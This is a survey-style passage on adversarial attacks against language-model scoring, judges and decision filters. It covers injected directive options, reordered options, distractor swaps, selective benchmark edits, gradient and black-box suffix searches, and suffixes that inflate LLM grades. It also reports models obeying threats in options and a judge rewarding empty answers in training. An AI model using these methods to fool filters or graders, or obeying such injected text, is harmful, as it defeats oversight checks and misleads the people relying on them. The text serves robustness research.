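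### Options that have nothing to do with the question

If the options affect the result this much, an absurd option should win if its own score is high enough. To test this, Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with text that no human test-taker would pick. In an example from their slides, a man takes a loaf of bread out of the oven and puts it on the counter. In the right ending, he slices it and serves it warm. The edited version replaces one of the wrong endings with a greeting to an audience.

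They wrote four such texts, each aimed at a particular way of scoring. The short greeting has two words and targets raw scores in the cloze format. The long greeting continues into the stock opening of a business presentation and targets length-normalised scores. For the symbols format, they wrote an instruction to ignore the other options, followed by a letter that it names as the best answer. The hybrid version has the same instruction, followed by a vague claim to fit the question. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

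| Irrelevant option | Format and score | Benchmark | Predictions moved | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short greeting | Cloze, raw | HellaSwag | 93.19% | 54.23 |
| Long greeting | Cloze, length-normalised | ARC-Challenge | 41.30% | 18.17 |
| Instruction | Symbols | MMLU | 27.47% | 11.53 |
| Vague claim | Hybrid, raw | MMLU | 24.69% | 8.60 |
| Vague claim | Hybrid, length-normalised | MMLU | 38.84% | 17.17 |

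Simple arithmetic explains the HellaSwag result. Suppose the right ending has 15 tokens with an average log-probability of −2 nats each, for a total of −30. Even if each token of a four-token greeting were much less likely, at −5 nats, the greeting's total of −20 would still be higher. The long greeting exploits the opposite bias, which favours stock phrases.

Accuracy fell by less than the share of changed predictions because many of those predictions were already wrong. For the instruction on MMLU, the attack success rate has to be calculated separately. Llama's original accuracy in the symbols format was 67.8 per cent, so a net loss of 11.53 points means at least 17 per cent of the initially correct predictions became wrong.

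### A score that counts only what the question adds

Cho and colleagues propose an alternative called Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, or NPSQ:

NPSQ(x) = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)]

The numerator is the part of the option's log-likelihood that comes from the question. The denominator is the largest value the numerator could take, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. NPSQ is therefore the question's contribution as a fraction of its maximum. It is 1 if the question makes the option certain, 0 if it leaves the option's likelihood unchanged, and negative if it makes the option less likely.

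In the earlier example, option X had a log-likelihood of −2.3 and option Y had −6.0. Suppose they score −4.6 and −7.0 without the question. Then

NPSQ(X) = (−2.3 + 4.6) / 4.6 = 0.50

NPSQ(Y) = (−6.0 + 7.0) / 7.0 = 0.14

X wins clearly. A greeting that scores −1.5 with or without the question would beat X by 0.8 nats on the raw score, but its NPSQ would be 0.

Under NPSQ, fewer than 0.17 per cent of Llama's predictions moved to either greeting, and accuracy changed by less than 0.05 points. Only the scoring rule had changed, so the greetings had succeeded earlier because of the standard scores.

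Instructions are harder to neutralise. Under NPSQ, the instruction in the symbols format still changed 10.13 per cent of predictions on MMLU and 11.29 per cent on HellaSwag. The vague claim changed 5.72 per cent on MMLU, although accuracy there rose by 3.31 points. Cho and colleagues point out that in formats that list every option, changing one option also changes the NPSQ of the others. Mistral 7B was less stable, and its accuracy under NPSQ dropped noticeably with both kinds of text.

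Without an attack, NPSQ was more accurate than the standard scores in the cloze format but slightly less accurate in the other two formats, where the information it discards improves accuracy.

NPSQ does not protect against an attacker who writes the judged text. In a decision system, that text would be part of Q, so NPSQ would count everything the attacker adds as a contribution from the question. This can make the attack easier. Assuming X does not change, the added text must raise Y's log-likelihood by 3.7 nats to match X on the raw score. Under NPSQ, Y matches X after a rise of only 2.5 nats, to −3.5.

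An attacker who can write an option and knows that NPSQ will score it could also exploit the scoring method. NPSQ gives high scores to strings that are improbable without the question and much more probable with it. An option that repeats an unusual phrase from the question could meet both conditions without answering the question. If such an option scored −30 without the question and −9 with it, its NPSQ would be 0.70, enough to beat X, even though X has a much higher raw score. Cho and colleagues tested texts designed to exploit the older scores but none designed to exploit NPSQ, so their results provide little evidence of how NPSQ would perform against an adaptive attacker.

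### Options that give orders

An instruction placed in an option can also mislead a model that generates its answer as text. In *Obedience or Vigilance?*, a short AAAI study, Liou, Tang and Yen (2026) added a fifth option, E, to 1,200 MMLU questions and left the original four unchanged. They tested one model, QwQ-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and recorded the answer it generated rather than comparing option probabilities.

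The most effective text asserted that a different letter was correct and told the model to choose E for that reason. QwQ-32B chose E about half the time, and its accuracy fell from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent. The starting accuracy was 50 per cent because the researchers had picked 600 questions the model answered correctly and 600 it got wrong. A plain request to choose E, or one with some flattery, succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, and accuracy rose to about 55 per cent. Liou and colleagues suggest that an odd option makes the model check its work. That may be right, but the model had already failed half the questions, and almost any change to the prompt might have corrected a few of them.

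*OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test by three of the same researchers and a fourth colleague. It adds an option E containing one of 16 kinds of directive to 1,000 questions each from MMLU, HellaSwag and the logic benchmark LogiQA. The directives include appeals to authority, promises of rewards, threats, flattery, contradictions, plain commands and imitations of a finished chain of reasoning. The 12 models, all from 2025, again wrote their answers, and a program extracted the letter from the final line. An attack counted as successful if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, whether or not the model chose E.

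Threats had the highest average success rate, at 19.8 per cent. Instructions and other tricks reached 13.6 per cent, rewards 12.7 and appeals to authority 9.2. Success varied widely between individual directives. An order to disregard the question, combined with the threat of a zero score for the whole exam, flipped 34.6 per cent of correct answers. Promising a huge sum of money flipped 4.2 per cent, and average accuracy rose slightly, so a few per cent of flips may come from just changing the prompt.

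That directive cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.7 per cent to 1.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 83.9 to 28.8. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the three on the unedited questions, rose from 79.8 to 84.8, so higher accuracy on those questions doesn't guarantee robustness. In a physics example, one model worked out the correct answer but chose E, calling it "the safest bet". It had treated a threat from an unknown source as one of the exam's rules.

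The directive's position also mattered. When Liou and colleagues swapped option E with one of the first four, the average success rate rose from 15.6 to 40.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 19.1 to 31.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Part of the increase may have occurred because the swap sometimes moved the right answer into the unfamiliar fifth position.

They also tested four models on two tasks closer to real use. In one, the model picked a tool from ten candidates plus the injected one, and threats succeeded 16.4 per cent of the time. In the other, it judged which of two responses was better, with the directive as a third candidate, and threats succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time. The second figure probably overstates the effect of threats, because even appeals to authority flipped 10.3 per cent of correct judgements in that task while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests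 that many of those judgements were unstable anyway.

Scoring doesn't explain all of the problem. A meaningless greeting is chosen because of the way a program compares strings, but an instruction can change the result even when the model writes a full answer. Cho and colleagues changed 27 per cent of predictions with an instruction, while a plain request to choose E changed 6.4 per cent in *OI-Bench*. The models, wording and ways of counting all differ, so these figures don't show that having a model write its answer is safer than scoring the options.

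### Reordered options

Well before anyone injected directives, researchers had found simpler ways to disrupt multiple-choice answers, the simplest being to reorder the options. Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, read the probability of each option letter and tried one order after another until the model made a mistake. The model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly in every order (24 orders for four options).

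On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 64.7 to 33.2 per cent under this test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.8 to 40.4. On BoolQ, whose questions have only two options, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 61.8 to 8.2 per cent. The model was therefore right in the original order and wrong after the swap on more than half the BoolQ questions, so it must have picked the same letter both times on those questions.

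Zong and colleagues stress that many results are below chance, but they compare how often a model is right in every order with the chance of guessing right once. Someone guessing afresh each time would get a two-option question right in both orders only 25 per cent of the time, and would almost never get a four-option question right in all 24 orders. The BoolQ result is below even 25 per cent, but many of the MMLU results are less surprising than they look.

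They also argue that the effect goes beyond a preference for certain positions. Llama 2 7B scored above 25 per cent on MMLU wherever they placed the right answer, but only 6.2 per cent when it had to answer correctly in every order of the options. Some of that difference arises because more orders give the model more chances to fail. It scored 27.3 per cent when it had to be right in only four orders, produced by rotating the options. The stronger evidence is that contextual calibration, Zhao and colleagues' method for removing a fixed preference for certain labels, raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy under attack only from 33.2 to 35.8 per cent. Such a preference therefore can't explain most of the failures.

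Later work found much smaller effects in larger models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the right MMLU answer in each of the four positions in turn and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. The models generated their answers, and the measure differs from Zong and colleagues' worst case, so the figures aren't comparable. Without worked examples, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step reduced Qwen's gap to 5.1 points, but with five worked examples and no reasoning it reached 56.9. Results were worse in other languages, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning.

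A model's accuracy also affects whether position bias can be detected. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four commercial models that found statistically detectable position bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60 and 95 per cent. This is to be expected, since a small bias does not change an answer that leads by a wide margin. The same paper cites a comparison in which written answers were more stable under reordering than first-token probabilities when the two disagreed. This is some evidence against scoring, at least by first-token probabilities.

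Typed decision models can't think step by step, so they lack one of the remedies that worked for generative models. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Jev compared pairs of statements in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8 per cent of pairs in one study and 8.5 per cent in another, while repeating an identical request changed it 1.4 per cent of the time. LAYA's developers knew of a similar weakness. *Maya a1* (2026) quotes a comment in their code saying that the logits of five identical options differed by up to 3.59. At a calibration temperature of 1, that would make the option in the best position 36 times as probable as the one in the worst.

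Average accuracy can hide these effects. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) compared two random orders of the same options on models similar to Jev. When the options formed a scale, the two orders led to the same decision on only 58 to 78 per cent of items, but overall accuracy changed by less than one point, partly because new errors and corrections cancelled out. With unordered categories, at least 95.6 per cent of decisions stayed the same. Someone who benefits from a particular error would notice it, but an operator who monitors only accuracy might never do so.

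Shuffling answer options evens out a model's fixed preference for a position but doesn't remove clues in their wording. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), researchers hid the questions of a legal test from three models and moved the right answer through all four positions. The models' average accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of its value in the original order, so the clues to the right answers were in the wording of the options.

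### More tempting wrong answers

Adversarial distractors are wrong options chosen to mislead a particular model. They look like normal answers, unlike a greeting or a threat. In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks* (2024), Xian, Lee and colleagues replaced a drug or disease name in a wrong answer to a medical exam question with another name of the same kind, leaving the right answer unchanged. The attack was black-box and used only the model's chosen answer, not its probabilities.

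The method picks replacements according to their distance from the right answer in an embedding, a numerical map on which related terms lie close together. If hⱼ is the distance of name j, its chance of selection is

P(name j) = hⱼⁿ / (h₁ⁿ + … + hₘⁿ)

A negative n makes names close to the right answer more likely to be chosen, a positive n makes distant names more likely, and n = 0 makes every name equally likely. One biomedical Llama model had 77.1 per cent accuracy on disease questions from a US medical exam before any names were replaced. A single replacement flipped 9.5 per cent of its correct answers when the new name was random, 11.3 per cent when it was distant from the right answer and 18.5 per cent when it was close.

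With up to eight attempts per question, the rates were much higher, but some of them mean little. The rate for Flan-T5-xl was 61.7 per cent on one set of disease questions, but its accuracy before the attack was 26.1 per cent, about what guessing would achieve with four options. Many of the correct answers it lost were therefore probably lucky guesses. The 48.4 per cent rate for Palmyra-Med-20B on the same questions is more informative, because that model answered 62.4 per cent of them correctly before the attack.

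Close replacements can also make a question unfair. One successful attack offered "diabetes" as a wrong answer when the right one was type 2 diabetes, and a person might reasonably object to that question too. Errors caused by distant replacements are harder to blame on an unfair question. A few obscure drugs and rare chromosomal disorders worked repeatedly across different questions and models, much as a universal suffix would.

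Misleading options also arise without an attacker. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) tested how well models interpret young children's nonverbal behaviour. Each question had one wrong answer written by an expert and two written by a Qwen model. The expert's option attracted 22.1 per cent of errors, and the generated ones about 39 per cent each. The generated options may be more tempting, or they may be more nearly correct, since the researchers didn't verify every option. Either way, the score depends considerably on who writes the wrong answers.

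### Lowering one model's score and sparing others

Most edits to a benchmark lower many models' scores, but a company that wanted to climb a leaderboard would prefer edits that lower only its competitor's score. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) looked for such edits in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, using 285 MMLU questions and three models: Qwen2-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They changed the wording of the question or the instruction, but not the answer options.

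For their main experiments, the researchers ran the models on their own machines and used the probabilities of the four letters to guide the search. They then had the model generate a single token as its answer. With no randomness in the choice of token, this gives the same result as first-token scoring whenever the most probable token is one of the letters, so scoring the options and generating an answer are nearly equivalent here.

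One attack replaces words with alternatives that fit the context. It cut Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 74 to 52 per cent when aimed at that model. Llama's accuracy fell from 69 to 60 per cent and Mistral's from 59 to 51, so Llama moved from second place to first. An attack that introduces typing errors was mostly weaker.

Dubrovsky and colleagues then had the search accept an edit only if the target model answered incorrectly and the other two answered correctly. With Mistral as the target, word replacement lowered its score from 59 to 46 per cent, while Qwen stayed at 74 per cent and Llama gained two points. The other models' scores held up at least partly because the search had rejected edits that harmed them. The experiment does show that enough selective edits exist to change a model's score substantially.

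They also trained a separate model to write selective paraphrases, a method that doesn't require access to the target model's internals. After several rounds of training, its paraphrases lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81 to 71 per cent and reduced the other two models' accuracy much less. Training it in the opposite direction raised Qwen's accuracy to 86 per cent but lowered Llama's by 16 points.

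The experiments used few questions, and a one-point difference on 285 questions is only about three answers. The edits had to pass automatic checks of meaning and grammar, but these can miss changes that matter. Some edits inserted odd words such as "altitude" into technical questions, and a model that answers such a question wrongly hasn't necessarily misread it. Still, a benchmark's publisher could favour one model through wording that looks like ordinary editing, without changing the answer key.

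### From an edited benchmark to a real attacker

Editing a benchmark makes it easy to isolate a cause. Cho and colleagues needed no search algorithm to find out why raw scores fail. They replaced one option with the same greeting thousands of times, and the effect disappeared when they changed the scoring rule. An experiment on real complaints would need people to establish the right answer for each one and check that the added text hadn't changed it.

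But few real attackers can write an answer option, and the greeting's success depends on the cloze format, which typed decision models normally don't use. The 93 per cent result on HellaSwag is therefore a poor estimate of the danger to a deployed filter, although it is a good measure of a fault in one scoring method.

The tool-choice test in *OI-Bench* is the closest match to a real threat, because outsiders can write the descriptions of the tools a model chooses from. This makes it practical for them to attack a model with an option that contains instructions, though such an option might be easy to notice.

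## Experiments that optimise added text with access to model weights

Cho and colleagues wrote their irrelevant options by hand, using what they knew about each score. An attacker who has a model's weights can instead use a program to search for effective text. Most of these searches add the text to the end of the text being judged. The attacker's access to the text is therefore more realistic than in the benchmark edits, but their knowledge of the model is much less realistic.

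### How gradients guide the search

The search needs a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. For a decision, the natural choice is the right option's lead over the target option. An attacker who wants a universal suffix averages it over many example texts:

loss = average of [score(right option) − score(target option)]

A common alternative loss is −log P(target). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) used this loss and introduced greedy coordinate gradient search to make chat models comply with harmful requests.

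A language model first converts each token into a vector called its embedding. The gradient gᵢ gives the direction in which a small change to the vector at position i would raise the loss fastest. If token b replaces token a at that position, then

estimated change in loss = (e_b − e_a) · gᵢ

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield this estimate for every token at every position. Testing each swap directly would take a million runs for a ten-token suffix and a vocabulary of 100,000.

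The estimate is often wrong because a gradient describes tiny changes, whereas replacing a token is a jump to a different vector. Programs therefore use the estimates only to shortlist replacements. Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*. The program picks a position at random and draws a replacement from the 256 tokens with the best estimates. It makes several altered suffixes this way, runs the model on each, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process. The search tends to get stuck where no single swap helps, so Yamamura and Ganguli ran 1,000 rounds from each of ten starting points.

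The basic idea predates chat models. As Soor, Ghosh and Sur recount in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (2025), HotFlip used gradients in 2017 to choose which characters or tokens to change in a single input. In 2019, universal adversarial triggers used one fixed string to lower accuracy on many inputs. In 2020, AutoPrompt used a similar search to build prompts that helped a model with its task.

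### Blending tokens to make the problem continuous

Soor and colleagues avoid swapping tokens during the search. Their program gives every vocabulary entry v an adjustable weight W at each suffix position k, and turns the weights into proportions:

P(k, v) = exp((W(k, v) + g(k, v))/τ) / sum of the same expression over the vocabulary

The model then receives a blend of all the embeddings in these proportions. A blend of 70 per cent one token and 30 per cent another corresponds to no real text, but it can change gradually, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust the weights. The term g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Picking the entry with the largest W + g selects each token with the probability that a softmax over the weights gives it. The noise therefore makes the program try different tokens while favouring those with larger weights. When training ends, the program drops the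 noise and takes the entry with the largest weight at each position.

Lowering τ makes a blend more closely resemble a single token. Without noise, weights of 2, 1 and 0 give the leading token 67 per cent of the blend at τ = 1 and over 99.9 per cent at τ = 0.1. But Soor and colleagues lower τ only from 1.0 to 0.9, which raises the 67 per cent to about 70. Unless the weights move far apart, the program may improve a blend for its whole run and then output a string that behaves differently. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had already used the same relaxation against models with discrete inputs.

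They also bar the suffix from containing label words, non-English characters and control symbols, so it can't simply name the wrong answer.

### Four tokens against three small models

Soor and colleagues trained suffixes of four, six and ten tokens on Qwen2-1.5B, then tried them on that model and on two others, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama. The five tasks were judging film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), spotting paraphrases (MRPC), answering yes-no questions (BoolQ) and choosing the sensible way to do something physical (PIQA). Each cell gives the accuracy without worked examples, followed by the change in percentage points after adding the four-token suffix:

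| Task | Qwen2-1.5B | Phi-1.5 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91%, −17.2 | 71%, −28.9 | 45%, −2.3 |
| RTE | 83%, −5.5 | 57%, −14.1 | 57%, −9.4 |
| MRPC | 77%, −28.1 | 73%, −45.3 | 73%, −40.6 |
| BoolQ | 74%, −16.4 | 69%, −0.8 | 49%, −14.1 |
| PIQA | 64%, −6.3 | 48%, −0.8 | 55%, −3.1 |

Each suffix was optimised on a mix of examples from all five tasks at every training step, then tested on new questions from the same tasks. The experiment is therefore evidence that suffixes transfer between models, but not that they transfer to unfamiliar tasks. Longer suffixes were no better overall. All the changes in the table are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each test set had 128 questions, so a loss of 0.8 points would correspond to a single question.

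According to the paper, putting four worked examples in the prompt weakens the attack. But in its figures for Qwen, the four-token suffix reduced accuracy more on all five tasks when the prompt had examples. The losses on SST-2 and BoolQ are also identical at all three suffix lengths in that setting, so there may be a copying error.

The calibration in the title is meant to separate the suffix's effect from the model's existing preference for certain labels. For a label with one spelling, the calibrated loss is

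−log P(label | input, suffix, answer cue) + log P(label | answer cue)

and the program tries to make it as large as possible for the correct label. But the second term doesn't contain the suffix. It is a constant, and subtracting a constant can't change which suffix comes out best. If a label has several spellings, the term only changes how much each spelling counts. A suffix that makes "no" more likely after every input would still get full credit.

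Suffixes of four, six and ten tokens, with no words in common, all lowered Phi-1.5's accuracy by 45.3 points on MRPC and 14.1 on RTE. Its accuracy fell from 73 per cent to about 27 on MRPC and from 57 to about 43 on RTE, so the before and after figures for each task add up to about 100. The simplest explanation is that Phi-1.5 gave nearly every question the same answer before the attack and the opposite answer afterwards. If so, it could hardly do these tasks even before the attack, and the suffixes didn't damage its ability to do them.

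The same researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025). The program samples whole suffixes, scores each by how much it raises the calibrated loss, and makes the tokens of successful suffixes more likely in the next round. This method needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients. A four-token suffix trained on Qwen lowered that model's score by 14 points on SST-2, 22 on RTE, 46 on MRPC, 11 on BoolQ and 4 on PIQA.

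Qwen's accuracy on MRPC fell by 43 to 50 points whichever of the three models the suffix came from. Qwen's own suffix did not work best, although a suffix would be expected to work best on the model it came from. This suggests that many odd strings could have had the same effect, but neither paper tests random text of the same length.

The comparisons with older methods are also unreliable. Both papers tested the 2019 trigger method on Qwen2-1.5B with four tokens and no worked examples. It reduced average performance across the five tasks by 1.6 points in one paper and 13.4 in the other. That difference is nearly as large as the advantage the Gumbel-Softmax paper reports for its own method.

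### Pushing one option or damaging the judgement

Accuracy can fall because the added text favours one option on every input, or because it leaves the model less able to tell inputs apart. Let m be the score for "block" minus the score for "allow". A simple model of the attack is

new m = a × m + b

where b is a push towards one option and a is the share of the model's discrimination that survives. Suppose two harmful messages have margins of 3 and 1, and two harmless ones −1 and −3. With a = 1 and b = −4, the margins become −1, −3, −5 and −7. With a = 0 and b = −1, all four become −1. The filter allows everything in both cases, so its accuracy is 50 per cent overall, 0 on harmful messages and 100 on harmless ones. But after the push, the harmful messages still score higher than the harmless ones, and a cut-off at −4 would separate them perfectly. After the damage, no cut-off would.

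Either a pure push or damage gets a single message past the filter. After a pure push, the model still detects the harmful message but the decision rule doesn't flag it, whereas after damage the model no longer detects it.

Several controls help to tell them apart. Random text of equal length measures how much any clutter would do. Inputs that played no part in the search rule out a suffix that fits only its training examples. The calibrated score also works as a control if the baseline includes the suffix:

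log P(option | input, suffix) − log P(option | neutral text, suffix)

This removes a constant shift, so if accuracy returns, the shift was the main effect. Researchers can also check by ranking the attacked inputs by margin, since a constant shift would not change their order. They can then run the search again with the opposite target. The effect should follow the new target if the attack is directed, but there is no reason to expect this if the damage is generic.

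Some later work includes the simpler controls. *FlipJev* (2026) found universal suffixes without access to weights. It reports that the suffixes flipped 114 of 264 held-out documents, while a neutral note flipped none.

### Suffixes on the worked examples

An attacker can also alter the worked examples that come before the judged text, without changing the text itself. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) assume that a malicious publisher supplies a model together with its example prompts. Their attack uses gradients to find short suffixes that make the model answer "positive", and adds one to the text of each example. It leaves the examples' labels, the instruction and the user's review unchanged.

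The researchers report accuracy separately for positive and negative reviews, which shows the direction of the errors. With eight unaltered examples, Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 97.4 per cent of positive and 81.0 per cent of negative SST-2 reviews. With suffixes on the examples, it got all the positive reviews right and all the negative ones wrong. A reader who saw only the overall accuracy, roughly 50 per cent, might have concluded that the model was answering at random.

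Another attack in the comparison serves as a control because it introduces misspellings and similar changes into the examples. It left Llama 3.1 at 83.6 per cent on positive reviews and 85.8 per cent on negative ones, so messy examples don't explain the result. It remains unknown whether Llama's scores still separated positive reviews from negative ones. A model that answers "positive" every time may have lost the ability to tell them apart, or its scores may only have shifted a long way towards "positive".

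More examples made the attack stronger. With two examples, accuracy on negative reviews fell from 86.0 to 73.4 per cent, and with four it fell from 91.6 to 8.2 per cent. Developers add examples to improve accuracy, but each one is another place to insert hostile text. A customer whose complaint ends up in a company's prompt would normally control just one example, so these figures apply more to a compromised supplier than to that customer.

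### Graders that read the probability of each score

Automated graders often return a probability-weighted average, as OpenAI's scale questions do. On a scale from 1 to 5, the grade is

grade = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Nearly every change to the text moves the grade a little, so an attacker can tell whether a search is making progress. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, used this in a simple search. They tried the words in an English word list one at a time, kept the word that raised the average grade most, and then looked for the next one. They searched on FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters, using only 40 summaries of news articles, and tested the resulting phrase on articles that the search hadn't used.

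Adding a four-word phrase, mostly extravagant praise, raised the average grade for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74. An average of 4.74 requires the top score to receive at least 74 per cent of the probability. A summary with the phrase attached ranked 1.03 on average among 16 summaries of the same article, where the middle rank is 8.5. The phrase raised the average grades of the 16 summarising systems by roughly the same amount, from between 3.61 and 3.79 to between 4.62 and 4.77. The grades of individual summaries may have converged more than these averages show.

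Raina and colleagues continued the search with greedy coordinate gradient, starting from the phrase they had found, but the average rank worsened from 1.03 to 2.42.

The attack was much less effective when the model compared two summaries. The grader ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, and a four-word phrase raised the attacked summary's average chance of winning from 50 to 51.3 per cent. The researchers first thought this was because the phrase has to make "A" more likely in one order and less likely in the other. But the attack hardly improved when they always put the attacked summary in the same position, so something else about comparing summaries must make the attack harder.

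Their abstract says that transferred phrases make other models give maximum scores to any text, but the detailed results are less consistent. The phrase described above raised Llama 2 7B's average grade from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered Mistral 7B's from 1.92 to 1.83 and GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52. Phrases that targeted the continuity of dialogue responses transferred much better.

Yamamura and Ganguli attacked a grader that writes an analysis of a student's essay before giving a score. Attacking the first output token would have been useless because that token belongs to the analysis, so they looked for the score in the model's internal activations. A linear function of the activations halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, taken at the end of the essay, predicted the final score with a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. They then used the gradient search to look for suffixes that pushed these activations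 in the direction associated with the top score.

The suffixes raised grades on essay topics and prompt templates that the search hadn't used. One also worked on several other models, including Google's Gemini 1.5, though it tended to have less effect on the larger model of each pair and sometimes lowered the grades of weak essays. When the researchers replaced the suffixes' words of praise with their opposites, grades fell. This is good evidence that the suffixes didn't raise grades merely by disrupting the model, since similarly cluttered text raised or lowered grades depending on its meaning.

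All three suffixes contained the word that chat formats use to mark the user's turn, and removing it greatly weakened them. Yamamura and Ganguli suspected that the model had learned to treat text after that word as the user's own. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B twice on about two million conversations, once with the usual format and once with a new symbol in place of the word. The suffixes had much less effect on the second model, so at least part of the weakness comes from training rather than from how the grader reads out its score. But they didn't search for new suffixes against the retrained model, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

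### More natural text and larger judges

Gradient search usually produces gibberish. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports that such strings have a perplexity between a million and a hundred million. Perplexity is the inverse of a text's typical probability per token, so the model gives a typical token in these strings a probability of one in a million or lower. A simple check for high perplexity could catch many of them.

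Li, Wu and Liu attacked judges that decide whether a solution to a problem is correct by comparing the logits of "Yes" and "No". They searched among strings that a model might write by itself. Their program finds the tokens the model rates most likely where a solution belongs, builds candidates of up to seven tokens, and keeps those that change the judge's answer from "No" to "Yes". It needs the model's token scores but no gradients. The resulting strings have a perplexity between 1 and 100.

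The researchers report attack success rates above 90 per cent on 22 of 24 combinations of general-purpose judge and dataset, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The string replaced the whole solution, and an attack counted as successful if any string in a large pool worked. For Llama 3.3 70B on one set of maths problems, the pool of 936 strings had a success rate of 99.85 per cent, compared with 32.7 per cent for the best single string. When the researchers appended the strings to a wrong answer, which is closer to a real attack, the pools succeeded 27.5 per cent of the time on Llama 3.2 3B and at most 23 per cent on the Qwen and Gemma judges. They succeeded more often, 58.1 per cent of the time, on Omni-Judge, a specialised maths judge.

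They also checked how much the effect depended on unusual strings by removing every candidate with special symbols, role markers or answer-like words. In a test where the string replaced the solution, this cut the success rate from 30.4 to 1.4 per cent on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3 to 94.5 per cent on Qwen3-30B. A single everyday word of agreement made Qwen3-30B approve between 50 and 87 per cent of the responses it should have rejected, depending on the dataset. The search had found a real fault in this judge, but exploiting it took hardly any optimisation.

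Training another model against the judge exposed the same fault. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-30B's verdicts as rewards while a small model learned to solve maths problems. In five of ten runs, the judge approved at least 200 wrong responses. Across these and similar runs on a second dataset, 88 per cent of the wrongly approved responses were empty. They also did five runs with a verifier that writes out its reasoning in place of Qwen3-30B, and all five failed. When a response contained no answer, the verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the response.

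Larger models are only partly protected by their size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) ran greedy coordinate gradient against classifiers built from open Pythia models of different sizes. On four datasets (IMDB film reviews, Spam, Helpful and Harmless), extra computing power generally helped the attacker less against larger models. On two artificial tasks, checking a password and comparing word lengths, size made almost no difference. All the models in these experiments are older than the typed decision models, and most of the gradient searches ran on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

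## Experiments that query decision models as black boxes

Gradient searches need a model's weights, which TypeSafe and OpenAI don't publish for their decision models. But both services return a probability for every option, and in the autumn of 2026 several research groups showed that an attacker can use those probabilities to guide a search instead. Five of the experiments attacked the same version of Jev, 1.13, with success rates from 3.5 to 61.4 per cent. The differences must therefore come from what the attacker was allowed to write, which decisions and wrong answers were targeted, and how extensive the search was.

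### How returned probabilities guide a search

Most of these attacks use the same loop. A program adds some text to the judged text, sends the request and works out how far the attacker's target option is behind:

score = log P(target) − log P(strongest other option)

The attacker's score is the target option's log-probability minus that of its strongest rival, so the model chooses the target once the score rises above zero. The attack program tries many small edits, keeps those with the highest scores and builds the next round on them. With only two options, raising the target's probability from 0.05 to 0.12 raises the score from −2.94 to −1.99. With more options, the program also has to track which rival is strongest, because an edit can raise the target's probability but raise another wrong option's even more.

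Two small comparisons suggest how much this feedback helps. *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a search program on 140 of Jev's correct decisions. The program succeeded 7.1 percentage points more often when it used probabilities to choose which attempts to extend than when it used only whether an attempt had succeeded. *FlipJev* tried random edits without feedback on three long emails, and the wrong answer's probability never rose above 0.07. Its full search flipped the decision on one email and raised the wrong answer's probability to 0.48 on the other two.

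Rounding can hide this signal while the target is far behind. To work around this, Birur and colleagues' program first rewards any text that lowers the leading option's probability or spreads the probabilities more evenly, then switches to the margin once the target reaches 0.01. On Jev 1.13, the attack succeeded 26 per cent of the time when the target started below 0.01 and another option at 0.99 or more, against 62 per cent otherwise. Those decisions also have the widest margins, so we can't tell from these rates how much the missing feedback matters.

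Random variation causes the opposite problem, false successes. On attacked emails, Jev's answers to identical requests vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. Suppose a suffix gives the wrong answer 0.45 on average, with normally distributed variation and a standard deviation of 0.035. About one query in 13 will exceed 0.5, so a search through thousands of suffixes will find many false successes. The *FlipJev* program therefore sends each suffix that appears to succeed three more times and accepts it only if at least two of the three new answers are wrong. In this example, that cuts the chance of a false success to under 2 per cent.

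An attacker who wants a universal suffix also has to test the best suffix from the search on new inputs. *VisualJevBench* (2026) describes the same kind of search over changes to images, such as the position of added text or the angle of a rotation, and reuses the best changes on new images.

### Short suffixes that contain no command

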